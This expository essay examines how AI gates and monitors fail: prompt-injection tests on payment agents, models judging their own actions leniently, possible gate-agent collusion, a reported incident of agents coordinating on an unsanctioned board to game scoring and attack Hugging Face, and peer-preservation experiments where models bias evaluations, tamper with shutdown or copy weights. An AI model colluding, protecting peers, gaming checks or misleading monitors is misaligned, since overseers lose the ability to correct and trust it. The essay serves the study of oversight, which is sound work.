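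Truly independent records may be uncommon. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the only earlier design Zanolini found that checks payments against separate sources. The design counts how many separate organisations or systems an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a national sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations list, the two count as one source, because corrupting the original corrupts both.

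Pandey and colleagues applied this way of counting to 70,966 sanctioned people, companies and other entities. About three quarters appeared to rest on a single authority, and only about 15% on three or more. These figures probably overstate the number of independent sources, since authorities that look separate may share data. They also examined 450 open-source software packages. About 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but two of the three depended on GitHub, the code-hosting service, so no package had three independent records.

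A system needs more sources to correct a forgery than to detect one. If two sources disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong but can't tell which source is forged, so it has to stop and refer the case to a person. With three, it can go ahead on the two that agree, provided the attacker controls only one. In general, a system needs 2*k* + 1 independent sources to reach the right answer when an attacker controls *k* of them. Zanolini's two-source rule, with three records and one forgery, is the case where *k* is 1.

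Pandey and colleagues treat a supplier's bank account number as a fact that usually has only one source, so their system does not put it to a vote. It checks with the bank that the name on the account matches, and it checks that the account is on a list the company approved when it took on the supplier. A company without a second and third record of the account could not use Zanolini's rule against a changed account number, which is the fraud in the invoice example.

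Pandey and colleagues tested five current models by planting an instruction in one of five documents. The instruction fooled every model except Claude Opus 4.8. When agents using the other four relied on the model's reading of all the documents together, they made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. The system that read each document separately and counted sources made no wrong payments. But the same model still read every document, so a systematic misreading could produce the same error in every reading, even if the documents were independent.

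A model may be bad at deciding which documents count as separate sources. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after reading one news report, but 90% after reading three identical copies from different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one story lowered this only to 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, once told this, accepted none of the claims. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better, but ordinary code can enforce the count of separate sources without relying on any model's judgement.

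Code still needs information about where each document came from. Metales and colleagues used copy-detection software that detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A gate that treats differently worded documents as independent would therefore count each reworded copy as a new source. Pandey and colleagues avoid this by requiring every record to carry an identifier of its origin that an attacker cannot forge, but this works only for sources that can supply one.

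## Do models judge their own actions more leniently?

A gate with good evidence may still be too lenient when it judges its own action. This can happen when developers ask an agent to check its own work, which takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) use the title term for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. They found that this leniency depends largely on where the action appears in the conversation.

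### The same patch in different places

Khullar and colleagues had a model write a patch (a set of code changes) and compared its ratings of that patch in three formats. In the baseline, the user supplies the patch in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in the model's own earlier turn, or message, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model writes and rates the patch in one response. The patch is the same in all three formats, so its quality and style cannot explain a difference in the ratings.

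The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In some tasks, the models had to fix real software problems, and tests showed whether each fix worked. In others, the researchers planted code comments that encouraged the model to write insecure code, and they kept only the insecure patches. The computer-use tasks included phishing e-mails and a simulated office where an assistant could leak confidential documents.

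For the software fixes, the team used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests above a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches scored 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for bad patches than for good ones, so the bias would mainly make the model miss more bad patches.

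In one of the tests with planted comments, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals like this were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

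Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the insecure patches did not consistently reduce the bias.

### What triggers the leniency

Telling a model that it wrote a patch has little effect on how it rates the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh conversation and attributed each one to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings under the three attributions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

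Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find an effect of such labels. They had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale. That is about 7% of the range, close to the half a point in ten that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. The choice of story elements also has no right answer, which may make the score easier for a label to influence.

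When the researchers placed another model's patch in the rating model's own turn, the bias was usually much weaker and often disappeared, so the patch's position is not always enough to cause it. The models therefore seem to respond to something in their own output, although the experiments do not show what it is. In the phishing scenarios, however, the models rated actions they had not generated as less risky when those actions appeared in their own turn.

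The team later compared only ratings from fresh conversations and found little sign that models were more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. This narrows the worry to gates that judge an action inside the conversation that produced it. Claude Code's permission classifier and OpenAI's Auto-review both work in a separate session, even when the gate and the agent are the same model. Anthropic's self-assessment method for detecting misuse is closer to the risky format, since Claude receives the assessment question right after its own reply. But that question is mainly about the user's request, so leniency towards Claude's own actions may matter less.

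### Stored tests and live tests

Developers often test a gate on a stored set of actions, which lets them compare gates on the same examples. This can make a gate look better than it is if it will judge its own actions in use. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats that had made GPT-5 lenient, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the formats were harmless. Only the judge had changed, and a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-5 also scored 0.99 in a fresh conversation.

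The error also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose an agent rates nearly all the faulty patches in a stored set below 7 out of 10, so the developer lets it submit any patch it rates 7 or higher. If the agent rates its own faulty patches two points higher than it would rate someone else's, many that deserve a 5 or 6 will pass, and the developer won't see this in the results from the stored set.

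Tests that use stored text can even get the direction of the bias wrong. Khullar and colleagues presented ten models with stored essays on ethical questions as if the models had written them. Three models became more lenient on average, and seven became harsher.

In a live test, the agent produces the actions and the gate judges them in the format it will use in practice. This is harder to arrange because testers cannot write the dangerous actions themselves. Planting comments in the code was one way to get enough insecure patches. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tasks and prompts and did not study long, multi-turn sessions, so the size of the bias in ordinary agent work is unknown.

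### How much a fresh session helps

The simplest remedy is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask for a verdict there. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides separate evidence that this can matter. Tsui gave 14 open models without built-in reasoning the same error either in the user's message or in their own unfinished answer, then let them continue. The blind spot, which is the share of a model's success with the user's errors that disappears when the errors are in its own turn, averaged 64.5%. If a model with that blind spot reached the right answer despite 80% of the user's errors, it would do so for only about 28% of the same errors in its own turn.

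The models often had the knowledge to correct these errors, since adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But this test measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked, whereas a gate is explicitly asked to judge. That may be why planted errors had such a large effect here, while Khullar and colleagues often found little bias with actions from another source.

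The benefit was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made naturally. When Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a new conversation does not provide.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors.

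| Type of review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request as well | 23.8% |
| Second review in the original session | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review there could easily be chance. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small study, and Song had to exclude a run whose records could not be verified. The planted errors were also not the model's own mistakes, so the study may have missed some of the benefit of a fresh session. The reviewer in a fresh session still found only 27% of the errors, far too few for a gate to rely on.

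### Self-preference

Older studies tested whether a model prefers its own output to someone else's, known as self-preference. Self-attribution bias instead concerns how a model judges a single action presented in different ways, with no competing output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose or fell accordingly. They suspected that this recognition caused the preference.

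In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation for most of the measured self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be bad at judging other answers to it, whoever wrote them. To test this, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and checked whether the judge still chose the inferior answer. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. Some self-preference remained, particularly in larger models.

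In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer code would pass specific tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. GPT-5 mostly fails on hard problems, which may explain part of this ratio, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty. Errors were also rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. Still, the result shows that a fresh conversation and an objective standard do not guarantee an impartial verdict.

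Current models still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 2.94 positions. Doctors have not finished their review, so the study cannot yet show which rankings were right.

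### Hiding the author

If recognition causes some of the leniency, hiding the author should reduce it, but removing names is not enough. On the questions Ansari and colleagues used for this comparison, the gap was 1.24 positions when the judges weren't told which model had written each answer and 1.15 when they were.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had AI judges choose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question, one of which was the judge's own. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges became more likely to choose the correct answer. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions. For four judges added as a further check, accuracy in these cases rose by between three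 and seven percentage points. Mistral Small, for example, went from 27% to 34%.

The edits could also affect cases where the judge's own answer was right. When these cases were included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the more capable judges. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar benefit. Two Llama judges became more accurate or stayed the same against each of six competing models in cases where their own code was wrong, though some of these comparisons involved few examples.

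Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style entirely by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words. This made the judges more likely to choose their own wrong answers. Once the styles matched, the judges seemed to favour the answer they agreed with. Hiding the author can therefore reduce favouritism based on style, but it cannot stop a gate from approving a mistaken action because the gate would have made the same mistake.

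## Could a gate and the system it gates collude?

In collusion, the gate correctly judges an action to be bad but withholds that verdict because doing so serves an aim it shares with the gated system. This differs from a case where the gate approves a bad action because it would have made the same mistake, and so fails to detect the problem.

Logs may not show whether a gate made an error, was lenient or colluded. Suppose a coding agent asks to copy a customer database to an outside server, and its gate allows it. The log records one approval, whatever the reason. If the gate mistook the server for one of the company's own, it made an error, perhaps the same one the agent made. If it approved the request in a conversation where it had proposed the copy itself, but would have blocked the same request in a fresh session, it was lenient. If it recognised a leak and approved the request in order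 to let the data out, it colluded.

### The price of an honest report

Economists have studied this problem in human organisations since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can observe things about the agent that the principal cannot. In one example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the two have no hidden dealings, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer has nothing to gain by lying. But the engineer has nothing to gain by telling the truth either, so a small hidden favour from the worker is enough to keep the engineer quiet and make the engineer useless to the principal.

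Tirole's 1986 version of the model shows what it takes to prevent this. The University of Oslo's *Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation* gives a simple form. Suppose a job is worth 3 to the principal. Doing it costs the agent either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Without a supervisor, the principal does best by always paying 1. The agent then does the job in either case, and the principal keeps 2.

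Now suppose the principal hires a supervisor for 0.1. When the job costs the agent nothing, the supervisor finds proof of this 80% of the time, which is 40% of all jobs. The principal can then pay the agent nothing, which saves an average of 0.4 per job. With an honest supervisor, the principal therefore keeps 2.3.

The agent would offer a bribe of up to 1, the payment at stake, to keep the proof hidden. By assumption, a bribe is worth less to the supervisor than it costs the agent. If it is worth half as much, the agent's highest offer is worth 0.5 to the supervisor.

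| Arrangement | Principal keeps |
|---|---|
| No supervisor | 2.0 |
| Honest supervisor on a fixed wage of 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Bribed supervisor on a fixed wage of 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Supervisor who receives 0.5 for each proof | 2.2 |

A bribed supervisor is worse than none, because the principal pays the wage and learns nothing. The principal can prevent bribery by replacing the fixed wage with a reward of 0.5 for each proof the supervisor reports, which the agent cannot outbid. These rewards cost 0.2 on average. In general, honest reporting must be worth at least as much to the supervisor as anything the agent can offer for silence.

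The supervisor in this model can hide proof but cannot invent it. If it could invent proof, the same reward would also encourage false accusations. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a gate for every block would train it to block harmless actions too.

A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes accepting a payment to stop inspecting from misreporting the result of an inspection. An AI gate could collude by not inspecting if it chooses how much evidence to collect, as OpenAI's Auto-review can when it decides whether to make its own read-only checks. A gate that never collected the evidence would have no finding to misreport, so this kind of collusion would be even harder to distinguish from carelessness.

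### What replaces the payment

An AI agent usually has no money to offer its gate, but in Tirole's account collusion doesn't require money. Hidden payments in organisations are mostly favours, because cash leaves evidence. Workers cause less trouble in the workshop when their foreman protects them, and defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. These bargains are informal, and Tirole argues that they hold mainly because the same people keep dealing with each other.

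Two models may not need a bargain to collude. If training has given the gate its own preference for an outcome, it already has a reason to let through an action that leads to that outcome. In the numerical example, the equivalent would be a supervisor who is pleased whenever the agent gets paid. The principal could not prevent this collusion by banning bribes, since the agent gives the supervisor nothing.

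The closest equivalent of the supervisor's reward is training that reinforces correct reports. This training is harder to get right because a developer does not know how strongly a gate might favour a particular outcome, whereas Tirole's principal knows the most that the agent could offer the supervisor and can set the reward accordingly. The developer can also reinforce only those reports that someone can check.

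Besides a shared aim, collusion may require each party to recognise the other and anticipate what it will do. The gate needs to recognise the agent if it would protect only some agents, and to anticipate the agent's behaviour if staying silent achieves something only when the agent cooperates. It needs to do neither if it simply aims for a particular outcome and can tell that the action would bring it about.

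Shared lineage makes all of these easier. Two copies of a model have the same trained preferences, possibly including some that an earlier model passed on through harmless-looking data. GPT-4 has succeeded in picking out its own summaries, which suggests that a gate may be able to recognise a copy of itself, although the gate's instructions often identify the agent anyway. A copy can also predict what the agent will do by working out what it would do itself. But models from different developers can also acquire a shared aim, for example if both receive tasks that they can complete only by breaking the same rule.

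### What the message board showed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit given software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

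The agents shared an aim largely because of their situation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to find out how the automatic scoring worked so they could pass anyway. Their similarity probably helped them cooperate. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, and suggests this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

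METR found a few explicit trades, but agents mostly shared what they had learned without asking for anything in return. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

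The agents also failed to report each other. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Some thought reporting was not their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the message board instead.

The agents sometimes restrained each other. One asked the board for permission to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. Another refused, saying this would be social engineering (deceiving a person to gain access), and the first accepted the refusal. Sharing an aim therefore did not make the agents approve everything, although neither of them raised the matter with a human.

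All this is evidence of coordination but not of collusion by a gate, because the agents were assigned to complete their own tasks, not to check each other. Many believed that a model would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents expected this reviewer to fail them and looked for ways to mislead it, so they evidently did not count on it to help them.

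### A reviewer from the same family

METR's own investigation is closer to the case of a colluding gate. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three investigators to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of Sol lying about what it had read, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

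In one incident, an agent in the attack submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and the second agent said the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

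This could be collusion, but METR has no specific evidence that either reviewer understated the deception on purpose. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which would produce the same summary. Sol also made mistakes that protected nobody, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. Ordinary unreliability is therefore enough to explain the understatement, though it doesn't rule out collusion.

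The uncertainty affects some of METR's findings more than others. People can check the number of agents on the message board against the messages. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people depends much more on Sol's reading, and is also the kind of finding a protective reviewer would produce. People could test for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts and checking whether Sol had described its own copies more favourably than the other model's agents.

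### Models that protect other models

Experiments on "peer preservation" test more directly whether a model will withhold a bad report. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026) replicates and extends experiments by Potter and colleagues in which one model, the critic, can influence whether another AI agent, its peer, is shut down. In one scenario, the critic scores 20 of the peer's answers, and the peer is shut down if the score is too low. The answers are bad enough that an honest critic would have to fail them. In other scenarios, the critic can interfere with the shutdown setting or move the peer's weights to another server against its instructions.

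The critic also sees a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, which indicates how well the two have worked together. The replication tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. All five biased their evaluations in the peer's favour, and in most scenarios they protected a peer more when its trust score was higher. The size of the effect is much less certain. The results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some of Gemini's differed by more than 20.

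The replication includes results for a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three successive stages of training. The rates of four kinds of protective behaviour added up to 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%, so later training barely changed the total. But the model moved its peer's weights less often (down from 9.1% to 2.8%) and more often followed the rules only under monitoring (up from 0.7% to 5.0%). A developer who tested only for moving weights would have overestimated the improvement.

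These results are hard to explain as mistakes. An AI classifier examined Kimi K2.5's reasoning in runs where the model had protected the peer, and found that in 99% of them it had noticed the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, instead refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal may also interfere with oversight, but it isn't collusion, because the developer can see it.

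However, the models may have been acting out of a general reluctance to let someone come to harm, rather than loyalty to other AI systems. When the replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. The peer need not share this reluctance or even know about it. Either way, the developer still gets a false report, and a gate from another lineage might have the same reluctance.

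The effect of a good record fits Tirole's prediction that long relationships make it easier for a supervisor and an agent to collude. Tirole's remedies include moving supervisors between jobs and hiring outside auditors, who deal with each firm only briefly. A gate that starts each review with no memory of the agent has a similar advantage. AI control researchers also look for a monitor they can trust not to collude, usually a weaker model.

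### Telling collusion from error

A developer can rarely tell from a single approval which kind of failure occurred, but showing the gate the same dangerous action under different conditions can help distinguish them. The table gives the pattern to expect from the simplest form of each failure.

| | Unrelated agent, fresh session | Gate's own action, same conversation | Fresh session, but a block would defeat the shared aim |
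|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Leniency | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| Collusion | Blocks | Depends on the aim | Allows |

Suppose a developer plants 200 dangerous actions. The gate blocks 180 of them when a block only sends the agent back to try again, but 120 when a block would apparently get the agent shut down. The actions are the same in both cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop of 60. The gate can recognise the danger, but the consequences of reporting it have changed its verdict. Repeating the test with a human employee in place of the agent would help show whether the gate is protecting AI systems in particular.

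The gate's reasoning can provide further evidence of collusion if it identifies the danger and the gate approves the action anyway. But some gates leave no reasoning to read. For example, the first stage of Claude Code's classifier can approve an action with a one-word answer.

Finding no difference between the conditions would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a gate that recognises the test may report correctly only during the test. Potter and colleagues check for this in one scenario by comparing what the critic does when it believes someone is monitoring it with what it does otherwise.

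Neither METR nor *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a deployed gate that colluded with the system it was checking, but neither set out to find one. Without a comparison like the one above, a developer who found a colluding gate's approvals would probably count them as ordinary misses.

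## Can a weaker but more trusted model do the gating?

AI control researchers plan for agents that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. A monitor built from a similar model might do the same, so researchers distinguish between trusted and untrusted monitors. A trusted monitor is a model its developer judges unlikely to subvert oversight, usually because it is weaker. An untrusted monitor may be as capable as the gated system, or even a copy of it, and might collude with it.

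Weakness is a reason to trust a model because one that cannot recognise when an action serves its own aim will not collude, whatever preferences training has given it. But the same lack of ability makes it miss dangerous actions it would have reported if it had noticed them.

### What a weaker monitor gives up

Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better reviewers in Auto-review, and Anthropic's self-assessment also improves as the model does. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier flagged.

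A monitor's weakness would matter less if checking work were much easier than doing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. Writing a correct change to a program often takes a broad search, while finding a fault in that change may take only a few targeted checks. OpenAI's automated code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs while generating a small fraction of the text that the coding agent had generated to write the code.

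However, when the team cut the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test also included only already-known bugs. A strong model with a small reasoning budget also differs from a weak model, so the result is only indirect evidence about trusted monitors.

OpenAI has mostly chosen stronger monitors. In March 2026, it was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, and also running older models over the same sessions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real session had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. If agents are mostly just overeager, the stronger monitor is the better choice, because there is no scheming for it to collude in. But this evidence comes from the monitor itself, and it would look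 the same if the monitor were colluding.

The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately. This check is more independent, but it covers only misbehaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice.

### What reaches the human reviewer

Monitors in AI control usually select which actions a person will review, so their value depends on how many flags people can read. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trusted monitor flags 60% of the dangerous actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer then receives about 106 flags, 6 for dangerous actions and about 100 for harmless ones.

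The reviewer sees about 17 false alarms for every real danger, which is likely to cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. If the reviewer recognises only half of the real dangers, the monitor and the reviewer together stop 3 of the 10 dangerous actions. Another four are among the nearly 99,900 actions that nobody reads. Reading 1,000 of those at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the four.

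Suppose the company instead uses a stronger monitor with a recall of 90% and the same rate of false flags. The reviewer receives 109 flags, of which 9 are real, so the three extra catches add almost no work. But the stronger monitor might collude and flag none of the ten dangerous actions. If the probability of this is *c*, the stronger monitor catches 9(1 − *c*) of them on average, which is more than the weaker monitor's 6 if *c* is below one third.

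By that measure, a developer should accept a fairly untrustworthy monitor, but the average is a poor guide here. If the monitor colludes, all ten dangerous actions get through, and they may be far more harmful than an overeager agent's mistakes. Running both monitors and reading whatever either one flags would catch at least 9 dangerous actions if the stronger monitor is honest and at least 6 if it colludes, but would produce up to 200 false flags instead of 100.

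Real traffic requires a flag rate much lower than 0.1%. OpenAI's monitor raised no more than one moderate-severity alert per 20,000 sessions, whereas a 0.1% rate would have produced 20. Lowering the rate usually reduces recall. Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept this in their code reviewer because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

### Evidence for trusting a stronger monitor

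*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes claims about monitors that independent evaluators should test from inside AI companies, including that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue and that the monitors are trusted. Separating these two claims is useful because high recall on test attacks supports only the first. Using a weaker model as the monitor is one way to support the second, but there may be others.

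A trusted monitor might only need to be weak at acting covertly. If it were also excellent at reviewing code, a developer could trust it without giving up much skill. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report starts its safety argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities could change suddenly with scale. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests for covert capabilities on every new monitor.

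The Risk Report concludes that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and a direct assessment of their alignment. Separately, two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are at least partly independent, but a model that could hide its aims might distort the evidence for several of them at once.

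Anthropic also considers its safeguards likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only somewhat likely to do so if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. One possible reason is that pervasive misalignment in Claude could also affect a Claude model working as a monitor, because the two share a lineage.

One known fault is motivated reasoning, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. A monitor with this fault could accept a weak excuse for a dangerous action, even without collusion.

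Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking such arguments. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the report itself, and METR describes it as relatively lightweight. The review can therefore show whether Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but it adds no new tests of the models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

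Developers can also end up using a monitor to establish its own trustworthiness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among its methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Monitoring is a sensible way to find misbehaviour. But if OpenAI trusted a strong monitor because similar models had seemed aligned, and much of the evidence for that came from other strong monitors, a single shared fault could invalidate both the monitor's judgments and the evidence for trusting it.

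OpenAI's code reviewer shows how hard it is to get independent evidence. The reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model with different tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues write that there is no clean way to measure whether the model learns to avoid its own checks. They instead measured how often programmers changed their code after a comment from the reviewer. This happened for 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people, so they concluded that oversight had not meaningfully weakened. That measure includes only problems the reviewer reported, so a reviewer could score well without reporting the agent's worst faults.

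Planting dangerous actions and varying the consequences of reporting them, as in the test for collusion, would give better evidence. Red-teaming can add to this, but it mainly shows how well a gate resists outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged that the system met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined findings of hundreds of people in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Surviving such attacks is evidence of a classifier's skill, but the classifier could still favour another model.

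A developer might instead trust a monitor because of how it was designed. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) discuss Bengio and colleagues' proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could guard a more agentic system. Such a guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues object that if a trusted AI were that capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted one. This objection is weaker if checking work is easier than doing it, because a guard too weak or too slow to do the agent's job could then still review it.

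### A mathematical limit on filters

Ball and colleagues also prove that some models would defeat any weaker filter. They consider a powerful model that nobody trusts and a filter that screens its prompts. The filter's developer can test prompts on the model, but the filter cannot use the model's weights or internal workings when it runs. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which a filter much faster than the model cannot tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The filter must therefore block many harmless prompts or let harmful ones through.

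The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. The model has time to solve a puzzle that contains a harmful instruction, but a much faster filter does not. Ball and colleagues prove related results under other conditions.

| What the filter checks | How much computing it may use | Extra condition | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much less than the model | None | Time-lock puzzles exist |
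| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Model and malicious user share a secret | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | Any polynomial amount | Malicious user has the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists |
| Outputs | More than the model, but still polynomial | Harm is hard to recognise | Time-lock puzzles exist |

Theorists use "polynomial" to describe computing that remains feasible as problems grow. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and public-key encryption lets anyone lock a message that only the holder of a private key can open. The result about outputs matters most for a strong monitor, because it means extra computing power does not always help. It applies when nobody can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, as when a complicated business plan cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

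No one has proved any of these assumptions. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Internet security still depends on one-way functions and on public-key encryption, which requires them. The best-known time-lock puzzle is less secure because it relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes, which a large quantum computer could do quickly. But the theorem only needs some time-lock puzzle to exist, so breaking this one would not refute it. Even if all the assumptions were false, the impossibility proof would no longer apply, but that would not provide a working filter.

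The theorems have little bearing on ordinary traffic. They show that certain models would defeat a filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the repo", however, has not hidden anything in a puzzle. The theorems give no miss rate, so only measurement can show whether a weaker gate catches the resulting force-push.

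These results rule out the claim that a weaker filter misses nothing, if the filter is meant to work on any model without looking inside it. They also assume that harmless prompts vary, so they do not cover a gate that accepts only a few fixed requests.

### Gates that read the model's own activity

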